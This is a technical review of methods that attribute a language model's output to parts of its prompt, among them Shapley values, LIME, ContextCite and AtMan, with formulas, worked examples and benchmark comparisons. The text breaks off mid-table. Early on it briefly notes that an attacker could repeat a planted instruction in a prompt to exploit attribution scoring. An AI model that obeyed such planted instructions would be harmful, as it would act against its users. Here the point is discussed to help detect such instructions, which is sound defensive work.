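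Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose RISE, a method that scores a source by how much information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the context provides. An exact duplicate therefore gets no credit. They argue that crediting repetition would make it look as if many sources agreed, and that an attacker could exploit this by repeating a planted instruction.

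This worry has some basis. If A and a different source C each suffice, their Shapley values are both 0.4. If someone pastes in a second copy of A, each of the three sources gets about 0.27, so the two copies of A together get twice as much as C. But RISE has a worse problem in the simplest case, because by Sengupta and colleagues' own result, two exact duplicates both get zero. They illustrate the case with a walker who turns left after one person advises it and a second person repeats the advice. They want the first person to get the credit, but RISE would give neither person any. A user looking for a planted instruction that appears twice would then find nothing.

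The main obstacle to using Shapley values is the number of model runs they require. Exact values require one run for every subset of the sources, or 1,024 runs for 10 sources and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98. A common shortcut is to sample random orders of the sources, but each order still takes about one run per source, so 20 orders of 98 sentences take nearly 2,000 runs. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared Shapley values with leave-one-out for choosing which parts of a context to discard. It concluded that leave-one-out is a reasonable choice when compute is limited, but is less accurate and less robust.

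### LIME and Kernel SHAP

It is cheaper to ablate the prompt at random a limited number of times and fit a surrogate model to the results. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 to explain classifiers, fits a linear function

g(v) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where d is the number of sources and vᵢ is 1 if the ablation keeps source i and 0 if it removes it. The weights w are the attribution scores. In the fit, LIME gives more importance to ablations that resemble the original input, so its scores mainly describe what happens when little is missing. Users choose the measure of resemblance by rule of thumb, and a different choice can change the scores.

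Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, replaces the rule of thumb with a formula. An ablation that keeps k of the d sources has the importance

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources out of d. With ten sources, an ablation that keeps one or nine of them has an importance of 0.1, while one that keeps five has about 0.0014. For the full and the empty context, the formula divides by zero, which in practice means that the surrogate must match those two results exactly.

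With this weighting, fitting the surrogate to all possible ablations gives exact Shapley values, and fitting it to a sample approximates them. For sources A and B, the surrogate must predict 0.1 with neither source and 0.9 with both, so their two weights must add up to 0.8. Each source gets 0.4 because their effects are identical.

### How ContextCite works

ContextCite adapts this approach to generated text. Given a context, a question and a response, it takes these steps:

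1. It splits the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. It draws a number of random ablations, each of which keeps every source with probability one half.
3. For each ablation, it runs the model on the shortened context and records the probability p of the original response, or of a selected statement within it.
4. It converts each probability to a logit-scaled probability, y = log(p/(1 − p)).
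5. It fits a sparse linear function that predicts y from the list of sources kept.
6. It reports the weights of that function as attribution scores.

Step 4 converts the probabilities because a linear function can produce any number, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The conversion turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.20, and 0.1 into −2.20.

Step 5 uses a technique called LASSO, which chooses the constant b and the weights w to minimise

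(1/2n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − b − w·vⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where n is the number of ablations. The first part penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights, which pushes the weights of unimportant sources to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set λ to 0.01.

In ContextCite's main example, Llama 3 8B uses a 98-sentence article to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica in January. ContextCite needs only 32 ablations to explain the answer, about a third of the runs that leave-one-out would take. The two highest weights, 58.1 and 33.9, belong to sentences about temperatures at McMurdo Station and on the Antarctic Peninsula, and the next highest is 3.06. The attribution therefore leads the reader to a sentence that the model misread. The McMurdo sentence gives monthly means from −26 °C in August to −3 °C in January, but the model presents both figures as January temperatures.

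Ordinary regression with 98 unknown weights and 32 measurements has no unique solution, but LASSO can succeed because few sources usually matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it alone changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. For 95% of statements, at most 11 sources were relevant in news summaries and at most 6 in Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset with contexts of up to 353 sentences. In theory, the required number of ablations grows linearly with the number of relevant sources but only logarithmically with the total number of sources.

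The size of a weight means little by itself. For a long statement, removing one sentence can change the log-probability by dozens of units. But when Llama 3 8B stated that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, the highest weight was only 0.039, for a sentence in the article that describes him as the first premier of New South Wales from that party. The model may have learned this in training or inferred it from other mentions of the Liberals in the article, and the weight doesn't distinguish between the two. The LASSO penalty also makes small weights even smaller.

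### How accurate is ContextCite?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention, gradient size and the similarity in meaning between source and statement. They tested Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, and scored each method by the top-k log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score. They report that ContextCite matched or beat the other methods even with 32 ablations, and that up to 256 could improve it further.

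They also plotted the surrogate's predictions against the model's actual results for randomly chosen examples, this time using 256 ablations for fitting. The median rank correlation was 0.95 for 16 news summaries and 0.81 for 16 answers from Natural Questions, where the lowest was 0.37. In that example, the logit-scaled probability varied by only about 3 units across all ablations, compared with well over 100 in some of the others, so the surrogate had little variation to predict.

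ContextCite also found more influential sources than Kernel SHAP on five datasets, especially with few ablations. This is a good reason to prefer ContextCite for finding the top sources. The comparison measured the drop in log-probability, so it doesn't show that Kernel SHAP is bad at estimating Shapley values.

ContextCite requires a lot of compute for everyday use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say it takes 32 times as much as generating the response, although the runs can be done in parallel and the same ablations can be reused for every sentence of the response. Besides the problems of memory and of statements that follow from earlier parts of the response, they warn that removing a sentence may change what a pronoun in the next one refers to.

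Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when many sources contain the same information. In the example of A and B, fitting the surrogate to all four possible ablations without the penalty gives each source a weight of 2.20, whether either source suffices or the model needs both. Only the constant b differs, at −1.10 if either suffices and −3.30 if both are needed, and ContextCite does not report it. If either source suffices, the surrogate predicts probabilities of 0.25 with neither source, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both, but the true values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. They suggest testing the surrogate on a few ablations that it was not fitted to, which can expose errors like these. This would show the user that the weights are unreliable, but finding out why would still require removing groups of sources together.

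### Leave-one-out without a run for every source

ContextCite needs few runs because it assumes that few sources matter. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, make a different assumption and prove how many runs it takes to estimate every leave-one-out result. They give each token a variable w that goes from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed) and treat the log-probability of the response as a smooth function of all these variables. The gradient at 0 gives a first estimate of the effect of removing a token, but it can be badly wrong. If the log-probability is −1 − 3w², for example, the gradient at 0 is zero, although removing the token lowers the log-probability by 3.

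The method therefore also estimates the higher-order terms by measuring how the gradient changes in random directions. It then removes the few tokens with the most uncertain estimates, one at a time, to measure their effects exactly. The number of runs grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better.

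This guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, which they call stability. They found shrinkage consistent with stability in Llama 3.2 1B and tested the method on a small retrieval task, but larger models may behave differently. Each run also takes more compute than an ordinary one because it computes higher derivatives, and it needs access to the model's internals. In their implementation, the dial gradually masks the attention to a token, so the method measures something closer to AtMan's suppression than to deletion. Repeated evidence still gets a score near zero, as it does in any version of leave-one-out.

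### Averaging a token out instead of deleting it

Deleting a word leaves a gap in the sentence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* instead asks how likely the response would be if the word in that position were unknown. It puts every token in the vocabulary into the position and averages the results, giving more importance to tokens that fit the rest of the prompt:

A = log { p(R | prompt) / Σₜ q(t) · p(R | prompt with t in that position) }

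Here q(t) is the probability of token t given the words on both sides. Language models predict only from left to right, so the method computes q(t) with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of t after the earlier words by the probability of the later words given t, then rescales the products to sum to one.

Suppose that in the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", only "burgers", "fish" and "salad" could appear where "burgers" does, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the probability that "fries" comes next is 0.40 with "burgers", 0.20 with "fish" and 0.02 with "salad", the weighted average is 0.15 and the score of "burgers" is log(0.40/0.15), or about 0.98. A negative score means the response would be more likely, on average, with other words in that position.

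Negative scores can point to awkward wording. Llama 3.2 1B was given a prompt with the heading "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. It gave a rambling answer, and the second half of "Passage" had a negative score. Changing the heading to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. This is only one example, but it does test the score by changing the word it pointed to.

Averaging makes the altered prompts more natural, but it doesn't solve the problem of repeated evidence. The average always includes the original token, weighted by its probability q, so the score can never exceed −log q. If the rest of the prompt gives "burgers" a probability of 95%, its score is at most about 0.05, however much the prediction of "fries" depends on it. This limit probably explains part of the paper's finding that tokens with scores near zero tend to be easy to guess from their context.

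The method is also very slow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt would require 1.5 million altered prompts, though the paper suggests trying only the most probable replacements. The paper examined eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. On six of the models, it compared the score with LIME and four other methods, using infidelity, deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It reports that the score was better or about as good in most cases, but seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking.

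### When the model returns only text

All the methods so far need the probability of a given response. When that probability is unavailable, one can still remove sentences from the prompt, let the model write a new answer, and measure how similar it is to the original. Rezaee and colleagues adapted LIME in this way. Their prompts have about 15 sentences, which can be removed in more than 32,000 combinations, so the researchers use at most 1,000 queries per prompt.

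Their own surrogate method moves the queries to a training phase. An energy-based model learns to give a low number, or energy, to prompts and responses that belong together and a high one to pairs that don't. One part of its training contrasts the target model's responses with those of people or other models. The other part, which gets nine times the weight, contrasts real combinations of prompt and response fragments with mismatched ones. Without this second part, the model preferred a true source to a distracting one on the same topic 57% of the time, compared with 95% when trained on both parts.

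A second network then learns to select as few prompt sentences as possible, so that the selected sentences have low energy with the chosen part of the response and the rest have high energy. Training takes 20,000 queries to the target model, as many as LIME uses on 20 prompts.

Rezaee and colleagues tested faithfulness on WikiBio, where a model writes a short biography from a list of facts. They reran the model with only the selected sentences, then with only the remaining ones, and measured how well each result preserved the original statement. The table shows the difference between the two scores, and higher is better. Entailment is measured by using another model to check whether the new text implies the statement.

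| Method | Entailment, Llama 3.1 8B | Entailment, Gemma 2 9B | Similarity of meaning, Llama | Log-probability, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Matching similar wording | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
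| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Losing access to probabilities seems to do little harm here. On the entailment measure for Llama, leave-one-out scored 0.123 and LIME scored 0.149 when given probabilities, both close to the text-only version of LIME. The energy-based surrogate does slightly worse than text-only LIME on entailment and far worse on the other two measures, where word matching also beats it. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the best measure because the others reward copied wording. But models on this task mostly restate the facts they receive, so word matching is a strong baseline, and a surrogate that needs 20,000 queries ought to beat it more clearly.

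The paper's claim that the surrogate outperforms the model's own explanations holds for Llama but not for Gemma, whose explanations got the best entailment result in the table. Both are open models. The main results for GPT-4o mini, the only closed model in the study, concern plausibility. The surrogate's top sentence was among those that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked highest in 75% of cases. Each surrogate is also specific to the task it was trained on, so a company that uses a model for several tasks would have to train a surrogate for each.

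## How does AtMan find influential tokens?

AtMan works like leave-one-out, except that it weakens the attention paid to each token instead of deleting the token. If this makes the target much less likely, the token gets a high attribution score.

### The algorithm

Deiseroth and colleagues compute the scores for a given prompt and target in five steps:

1. They run the model on the prompt and the target, and record the target's cross-entropy.
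2. They pick one token of the prompt and multiply every attention score it receives by 0.1, in all heads of all layers.
3. They run the model again with these changes and record the new cross-entropy.
4. They subtract the first cross-entropy from the second. The difference is the token's attribution score.
5. They undo the changes and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next token.

In symbols, with L for cross-entropy:

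score(i) = L(target, token i suppressed) − L(target, nothing suppressed)

A positive score means that the token made the target more likely, and a negative score means less likely. If the target has several tokens, AtMan averages their cross-entropies. Suppose a two-token target has cross-entropies of 2.0 and 0.4, which average 1.2. If suppressing a word raises them to 5.0 and 0.6, the new average is 2.8 and the word's score is 1.6.

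A prompt of n tokens takes n runs plus the original one. The runs don't depend on each other, so a computer can do them in parallel.

Step 2 takes place after the head has computed its attention scores and before it applies the causal mask and the softmax. If H is the matrix of attention scores in one head, the new matrix is

H̃ = H ∘ (1 − Fⁱ)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries, 1 is a matrix of ones, and Fⁱ contains the number f in the column for token i and zeros elsewhere. The column holds the attention that other positions pay to token i (and that it pays to itself). The index in the printed formula could also refer to a row, which would hold the attention that token i pays to others, but the accompanying text specifies the column.

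Deiseroth and colleagues set f to 0.9. Since the formula multiplies each attention score by 1 − f, only a tenth of the score remains. Aleph Alpha's commercial interface uses the opposite convention. According to its reference page, *Explanation*, the parameter control_factor is the share that remains, and its default is 0.1. Someone who copied the paper's 0.9 into this parameter would suppress very little.

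### The burgers example

The target "fries" starts with a cross-entropy of 1.72, and "burgers" gets the highest score, given in the paper as 14.2. In the first version of the paper, from January 2023, Deiseroth and colleagues listed both numbers in a column headed "cross entropy". So 14.2 is probably the cross-entropy after suppressing "burgers", and the formula would give a score of about 12.5, the increase from 1.72.

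For the other five words, the cross-entropy after suppression is between 0.89 and 2.29, so their scores are between −0.83 and 0.57. "Burgers" ranks first with or without subtracting 1.72, but the subtraction shows that two of the six words have negative scores. Suppressing attention to either of those two words raised the probability the model gave to "fries".

A cross-entropy of 14.2 is surprisingly high. In natural logarithms, it means the probability of "fries" fell from about 18% to less than one in a million. Choosing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a cross-entropy of only 10.8, so suppressing "burgers" made "fries" less likely than a random guess would, even though fries are a common food to like. If the figure shows a real measurement, suppression must have done more than hide one word.

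One of the main arguments for AtMan, made by Deiseroth and colleagues, is that it avoids the unfamiliar inputs created by covering or removing parts of a prompt, because it doesn't change the value vectors. The prompt does stay intact, but the attention taken from "burgers" goes to the other words, so each head may pass on a mixture of value vectors unlike any it produced in training.

AtMan may also underestimate how much the last token of the prompt matters. The model computes the first token of the answer from the vector at that token's position, and the skip connections carry the token's own vector there even when AtMan suppresses attention to it.

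AtMan also credits a token with some of the influence of earlier tokens. In a footnote to the first version of their paper, Deiseroth and colleagues assume that the model processes the relevant information about a token mainly at that token's position. But attention mixes information between positions, so weakening attention to "burgers" also reduces the influence of information that position took from earlier words.

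### Influence functions

Deiseroth and colleagues introduce their formula with influence functions, a technique they take from a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang. Influence functions estimate how a model's loss would change if its training data had been different. Retraining a large model without one example is expensive, so the technique uses a derivative to estimate the result. In the AtMan paper, the influence of a small change ε to an input z is

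dL(z, θ_ε)/dε at ε = 0 ≈ L(z, θ₋) − L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and θ₋ for the parameters it would have if it had never seen the changed part in training. The paper then approximates θ₋ by suppressing a token of the prompt.

This last step is an analogy, not a derivation. A model that had never seen the word "burgers" in training would not have learned that burgers go with fries, but it might still attend to the unfamiliar word. Under AtMan, the model keeps everything it learned about burgers but receives little information from this one mention. If a prompt contains "burgers" twice, leaving the word out of the training data would also affect how the model handles both mentions, while basic AtMan suppresses only one at a time.

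A second problem with the approximation is that the derivative at ε = 0 describes the effect of a tiny change, but AtMan cuts the attention scores by 90%, so its score isn't an estimate of that derivative. The large change is arguably an advantage, because it can reveal effects that a derivative misses, as in the saturation examples for gradients.

AtMan's score is the measured effect of a specific change to the model's computation, so it can be interpreted without influence functions. Anyone with the model's weights can check it. But without a derivation, there is no theoretical reason to multiply attention scores by 0.1 rather than weaken attention in some other way.

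### When suppression strengthens a token

Multiplying attention scores has a flaw, which an example (not from the paper) illustrates. Suppose a head gives three tokens attention scores of 2, 1 and −1. The softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

Multiplying the first score by 0.1 gives 0.2, and the token's weight falls to 0.284, as intended. Multiplying the third score by 0.1 raises it from −1 to −0.1, so that token's weight rises from 0.035 to 0.082 when it should have fallen.

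Multiplying an attention score by 0.1 moves it towards zero, but the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, not on how close they are to zero. Scores of 0, −1 and −3 produce the same three weights as before, with 70.5% of the attention on the first token, but multiplying that token's score by 0.1 changes nothing because the score is 0. Scores of −1, −2 and −4 also produce these weights, but multiplying the first score by 0.1 raises that token's share from 70.5% to 85.5%, even though the multiplication is meant to suppress it.

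Two models could therefore give the same output for every prompt but get different AtMan scores, because one adds a constant to a whole row of attention scores. This violates implementation invariance, an axiom from Sundararajan et al. that You et al. also used to criticize relevance propagation.

Even among positive scores, the strength of the suppression varies widely. Before the softmax normalizes the weights to sum to one, suppression divides a token's weight by about 6 if its score is 2 and by about 220 if its score is 6, but hardly changes the weight if the score is near zero. A token's AtMan score may therefore partly reflect how high its attention scores were before suppression.

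Negative attention scores are possible in any transformer, since a dot product can have either sign, and there is some evidence that trained models use them. *The self hating attention head* describes a head in GPT-2 small that attends to words of similar meaning, so that "cat" attends to "dog", and suppresses each token's attention to itself. It traces this to negative eigenvalues in the matrix that compares queries with keys, which can produce negative scores. Where a token's score for itself is negative, multiplying that score by 0.1 would make the token attend to itself more, the opposite of what the head normally does.

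It is unclear how much this distorts AtMan's results in practice. The method changes all attention heads at once, so it may weaken a token in most of them and strengthen it in a few. Deiseroth and colleagues don't report how often the attention scores in their models were negative.

### Adding a logarithm instead

The flaw has a simple remedy. Instead of multiplying the attention score by a factor c, we can add log c to it. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, so adding log c multiplies the token's share by c whatever the sign of the score. If the token's original weight is a, its new weight is

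ca / (1 − a + ca)

With c = 0.1, a weight of 0.705 falls to 0.193 and a weight of 0.035 falls to 0.004. The new weight depends only on the original weight, so adding a constant to all the scores does not change it.

Deiseroth and colleagues discuss this variant in an appendix, for a different reason. They note that multiplying a score by 0 doesn't remove a token, because e⁰ is 1. In the example, the first token would keep a weight of 0.245. Removing it would require a score of minus infinity. Their formula adds log f to the score, where f must now mean the share that remains. With f = 0.9, as in the rest of the paper, the first weight would fall only from 0.705 to 0.683.

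They tested the additive variant on OpenImages, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. It did slightly better than multiplication when they suppressed one token at a time, and slightly worse when they suppressed similar tokens together. They kept multiplication for the paper because they preferred to combine it with suppressing similar tokens.

Aleph Alpha's commercial interface adds the logarithm by default. The setting is called control_log_additive, and *aleph_alpha_client package*, the documentation for the company's Python software, gives the same default. If the user turns the setting off, the interface shifts the attention scores by the lowest one and then multiplies them. The documentation prints the formula for this with two minus signs in a row, but the shift is presumably a subtraction, since adding a negative minimum would push scores further below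 zero and make the flaw worse.

With subtraction, the scores in the example become 3, 2 and 0, so multiplying by a factor below 1 can no longer raise any of them. But the lowest score is now 0, so multiplying it has no effect. The table shows the weights after changing either the first or the third token.

| Change to one token | New weight of the first token (was 0.705) | New weight of the third token (was 0.035) |
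|---|---|---|
| Multiply its score by 0.1 | 0.284 | 0.082 |
| Multiply its score by 0 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Subtract the lowest score from all, then multiply by 0.1 | 0.139 | 0.035 |
| Add log 0.1 | 0.193 | 0.004 |

The paper's method and the commercial default are therefore different, although both are called AtMan. Anyone who compares AtMan with another method should state which formula they used. The paper's benchmark results don't automatically apply to the product.

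### Suppressing similar tokens together

Single-token suppression, like leave-one-out, fails when the prompt contains the same evidence more than once. This is especially common in images. MAGMA, the model Deiseroth and colleagues used for most of their image tests, turns a picture into 144 tokens, and a panda may cover dozens of them. If AtMan suppresses one patch of fur, the model can still recognise the animal from the others.

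Their solution, which they call correlated token suppression, is to suppress a token together with the tokens that resemble it. They measure resemblance by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. When AtMan suppresses token i, it multiplies the attention scores of every token k by

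1 − 0.9 · s(i, k) if s(i, k) is at least 0.7, and 1 otherwise

where s(i, k) is the cosine similarity. Token i has a similarity of 1 with itself, so its factor is 0.1 as before. A token with a similarity of 0.8 gets a factor of 0.28, and one with a similarity of 0.7 gets 0.37. Just below the threshold the factor jumps to 1, so the token isn't suppressed at all. The threshold also keeps out negative similarities, which would give factors above 1 and amplify a token.

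This formula also helps explain why the additive variant did worse with similar tokens. Deiseroth and colleagues say that the logarithm skews the factors. Similarities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give evenly spaced factors of 0.37, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.10. The logarithms of these factors are −0.99, −1.27, −1.66 and −2.30, so the steps between them grow as the similarity increases.

AtMan computes the similarities once, from the vectors that enter the first layer, and uses them in all layers. This should work for MAGMA because its image vectors come from CLIP, which is trained to give matching content similar vectors. In the paper's example pictures, single-token suppression only occasionally marks the right object and often marks a patch at the edge of the image. Correlated suppression removes these edge marks. It also clearly improves the scores on OpenImages.

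However, correlated suppression means that a token's score no longer measures the effect of that token alone. If two patches are near copies and either is enough for the model to write "panda", both get a high score, because suppressing one also weakens the other. The scores correctly show that the pair mattered, but they count its effect twice and don't show that one patch would have been enough.

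The size of the group can also affect the score. A patch of plain sky may resemble 60 other patches, while a panda's eye resembles only a few. Suppressing the sky patch along with its similar patches changes far more of the model's computation than suppressing the eye and its group, and the formula doesn't correct for that. Huang and Chan found a similar bias in Soft-NS.

Correlated suppression is harder to justify for text. In models that don't add position information to the token vectors, all copies of "the" start with identical vectors, so suppressing one suppresses them all. Conversely, "Paris" and "the French capital" may fall below the similarity threshold although they refer to the same city. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that a separate embedding model such as BERT might give better similarities for text. Aleph Alpha's commercial interface leaves this feature off unless the user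 sets a threshold.

### Scoring chunks of text

AtMan can also suppress all the tokens of a sentence or paragraph at once and give them a single score. This reduces the number of runs and detects evidence spread over neighbouring words, which single-token suppression could miss.

In one demonstration, Deiseroth and colleagues asked questions about a contract of about 500 tokens. They split the contract at full stops, commas, line breaks and the word "and", which produced about 50 chunks and therefore required about 50 runs. When they asked which country the contract was based on, with "United States" as the target, AtMan highlighted the passage that mentions the laws of Michigan. Word matching would have missed this passage because the link depends on knowing that Michigan is in the United States. AtMan also found the passage with the date when they asked for the date in a different format.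 The paper presents too few such questions to show how often the method succeeds.

The commercial interface can score text by token, word, sentence or paragraph, or split it at a separator the user chooses. If the user doesn't choose, it defaults to the chunk size that gives about 30 scores. For images, the same settings correspond to grids of 12 × 12, 6 × 6 or 3 × 3 tiles, or the whole picture. The user can also ask for one score for the entire target or a separate set of scores for each of its tokens.

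Aleph Alpha's *Explainability* gives scores for single words. In the prompt "I am French. My favourite food is", with the target "cheese", "French" gets 1.214, "food" 0.790 and "am" −0.246. When Aleph Alpha changed the prompt to include the word "programmer", the model answered "pizza". "French" still had the largest effect, but its score was now negative because it made "pizza" less likely.

Two optional settings in the interface, both off by default, can hide this difference. One replaces each score with its absolute value, which would make "French" look like a reason for "pizza". The other rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the cheese example, "is" has a score of −0.010, so it had almost no effect. After rescaling, it would get 0.16, while "am", which counted against the target, would get 0.

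### Steering a model by amplification

The same change to the attention scores can also steer what a model writes. Deiseroth and colleagues amplify a token by making f negative, so that the factor 1 − f is larger than 1. In the first version of their paper, they used a prompt in which a man named Lucas says he likes soccer and math and then begins to describe what he has been working on. Without changes, the model continued with "my degree in computer science". It wrote about "the soccer field" when they amplified "soccer", and about "math and science" when they amplified "math". When they suppressed either word, the completions mentioned neither subject.

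Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* describes steering as a feature of the company's product. In one example, the prompt mentions soccer and basketball, and the model predicts that Lucas will play soccer today. After the user suppresses "soccer", the model predicts basketball.

These examples are evidence that changing the attention to a word can shift the output in a way that fits the word's meaning. This supports using the method for attribution, since a change that merely broke the model would not produce a sensible sentence about basketball. However, the examples are few and hand-picked, with no failure rates, and they don't rule out that suppression breaks the model on other prompts, as it may have done with "burgers".

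The sign problem applies to amplification too. In the worked example, doubling the first token's attention score raises its weight from 0.705 to 0.947, but doubling the third token's score lowers its weight from 0.035 to 0.013. Adding log 2 to the score instead raises the weight in both cases, to 0.827 for the first token and 0.068 for the third. If a user's selection covers only part of a token, Aleph Alpha by default reduces the change in proportion. For example, a factor of 2 applied to two of a token's four characters becomes 1.5.

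### How the settings were chosen

Deiseroth and colleagues chose the reduction of 0.9 and the similarity threshold of 0.7 by trying a range of values on a random sample of OpenImages. They kept the values that agreed best with the outlines people had drawn around the objects, and used them for text as well. Agreement with these outlines measures plausibility, so a different setting might better reflect what influenced the model, particularly in text. Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that other uses may need other values.

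In the same comparison, they report that masking a token entirely always did worse than suppressing a group of similar tokens more mildly. They conclude that information about an object is spread over many tokens, which AtMan has to suppress at once. This seems right for images, but the experiment doesn't show that mild suppression is better than full masking in general. The masked runs changed single tokens while the others changed whole groups, so grouping alone could explain the difference. It's also doubtful that the masking was complete, since the caption describes it as multiplying by 1 − f, and even multiplying by zero leaves a token with some attention. A fairer test would set the attention scores of the same group of tokens to minus infinity.

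Deiseroth and colleagues also tried changing the attention scores in only one layer at a time. No single layer matched the full method on either precision or recall, probably because skip connections carry a token's vector forward, so a token suppressed in one layer can usually still influence the next. Layers in the second half of the network seemed to matter more. They suggest that removing a concept takes a "critical mass" of suppression, but describe these experiments as preliminary.

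Deiseroth and colleagues also tried measuring similarity between queries and keys in each layer, using other embedding models, and applying different amounts of suppression in different places. They call the results promising but weaker than those of the final method. In one example picture, replacing the thresholded cosine similarity with a softmax gave a much noisier map. They also found that AtMan works better with chat models than with other language models, probably because developers train chat models to attend to their input.

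## How well does AtMan perform?

In tests by Deiseroth and colleagues, AtMan matched human annotations more precisely than every other method they tried. Two later groups, each presenting its own method, got less favourable results for AtMan, particularly when they measured faithfulness.

### Agreement with human annotations

The text test ran GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with about 6 billion parameters, on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about short passages in which annotators had marked the answers. The passages average 153 tokens and the marked answers 3.4. The image test ran the 6-billion-parameter version of MAGMA on 27,871 photographs from OpenImages in which people had outlined objects. Each prompt was a photograph followed by "This is a picture of", and the target was the name of an outlined object.

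Let xᵢ be the attribution score of token i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the token lies inside the annotation and 0 if it doesn't. Deiseroth and colleagues compute

precision = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ xᵢ

recall = Σᵢ (xᵢ / max x) yᵢ / Σᵢ yᵢ

and average each over all samples. They call the first average "mean average precision", although that name usually refers to a measure based on rankings, so their figures aren't comparable with most others of that name.

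Suppose four tokens have scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and annotators marked the first two. Precision is 9/12, or 0.75. Dividing by the highest score gives the marked tokens values of 1 and 0.8, which average to a recall of 0.90. Negative scores, which AtMan often produces, make precision harder to interpret. If the last score were −1, precision would rise to 0.90. The paper doesn't explain how it treats negative scores.

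Both formulas measure plausibility, because they compare the scores only with what people marked. A program that searched the passage for the wording of the answer, without running GPT-J, would get a precision close to 100% on SQuAD.

The results still provide some information about faithfulness. Deiseroth and colleagues chose tasks that only require a model to retrieve an obvious fact, and if GPT-J copies its answer from the passage, the marked words are a likely cause. But they don't mention restricting the test to questions that GPT-J answered correctly. They also show a passage with three questions where AtMan finds one marked answer completely, one partly and one not at all. In the last case, the words AtMan highlights instead seem related to the answer. GPT-J may have used them, but the formulas count them as an error.

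The table gives precision in percent. Its last row follows from how much of the input the annotators marked and doesn't come from the paper.

| Method | SQuAD, GPT-J | OpenImages, MAGMA-6B |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Chefer's method | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Input-times-gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Attention rollout | 23.1 | 43.6 |
| Equal scores for all tokens | about 2 | 56 |

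"Chefer's method" is the earlier of the two by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. It combines attention with gradients and relevance scores. On SQuAD, AtMan leads it by only one point, and Chefer's method has slightly better recall. The lead grows to 81.8 against 77.5 when only the middle half of the samples is averaged, so a minority of questions on which AtMan did badly probably lowers its average.

On OpenImages, AtMan's precision is five points higher than that of the next best method, integrated gradients. The outlined objects cover 56% of the average picture, so a method that gave every patch the same score would reach 56% precision. AtMan is 9.5 points above that level, integrated gradients 4.5 points above it, and rollout well below it. Recall is even less informative, since the same equal scores would get 100%. AtMan got 15.7% (13.7% in the paper's appendix) and Chefer's method 11.7%, which mostly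 reflects that both concentrate their scores on a few patches.

AtMan's precision on OpenImages fell slightly with larger versions of MAGMA, to 64.8 with 13 billion parameters and 63.6 with 30 billion. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that larger models have more complex explanations, which need not look more like human ones. This may be right, but the scores could also have fallen because AtMan is less faithful to larger models, and measuring overlap with outlines can't tell us which. The researchers also tested BLIP, a model with a separate network for processing the image, and AtMan again beat Chefer's method, by 64.6 to 59.7.

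The OpenImages comparison gives AtMan an advantage because its developers tuned its settings on a sample of the same dataset, using the same two measures, but ran the other methods without tuning. Chefer's method produced artefacts at the edges of pictures, perhaps because of the extra layers that MAGMA adds to a text model, but the developers didn't investigate further. Rollout doesn't depend on a target, so they appended the target to the prompt and collected attention only from the target's positions. The last two image patches then received most of the attention, and dropping the last patch improved the results.

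A more serious gap is that the tests omit leave-one-out. Deiseroth and colleagues ruled out LIME and SHAP because these would have needed several hundred thousand runs, but leave-one-out needs one run per token, as AtMan does. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether weakening attention to a token works better than deleting the token.

### The comparison with AttnLRP

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues tested AtMan alongside their own method, AttnLRP. The first three columns below give the area between the two deletion curves, in logits. The last two give the share of questions where the highest-scoring token was in the marked answer, followed in brackets by the overlap between the positive scores and the answer (1 is a perfect match). ViT-B-16 is an image classifier, and Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL are older open language models.

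| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2 7B, IMDB | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
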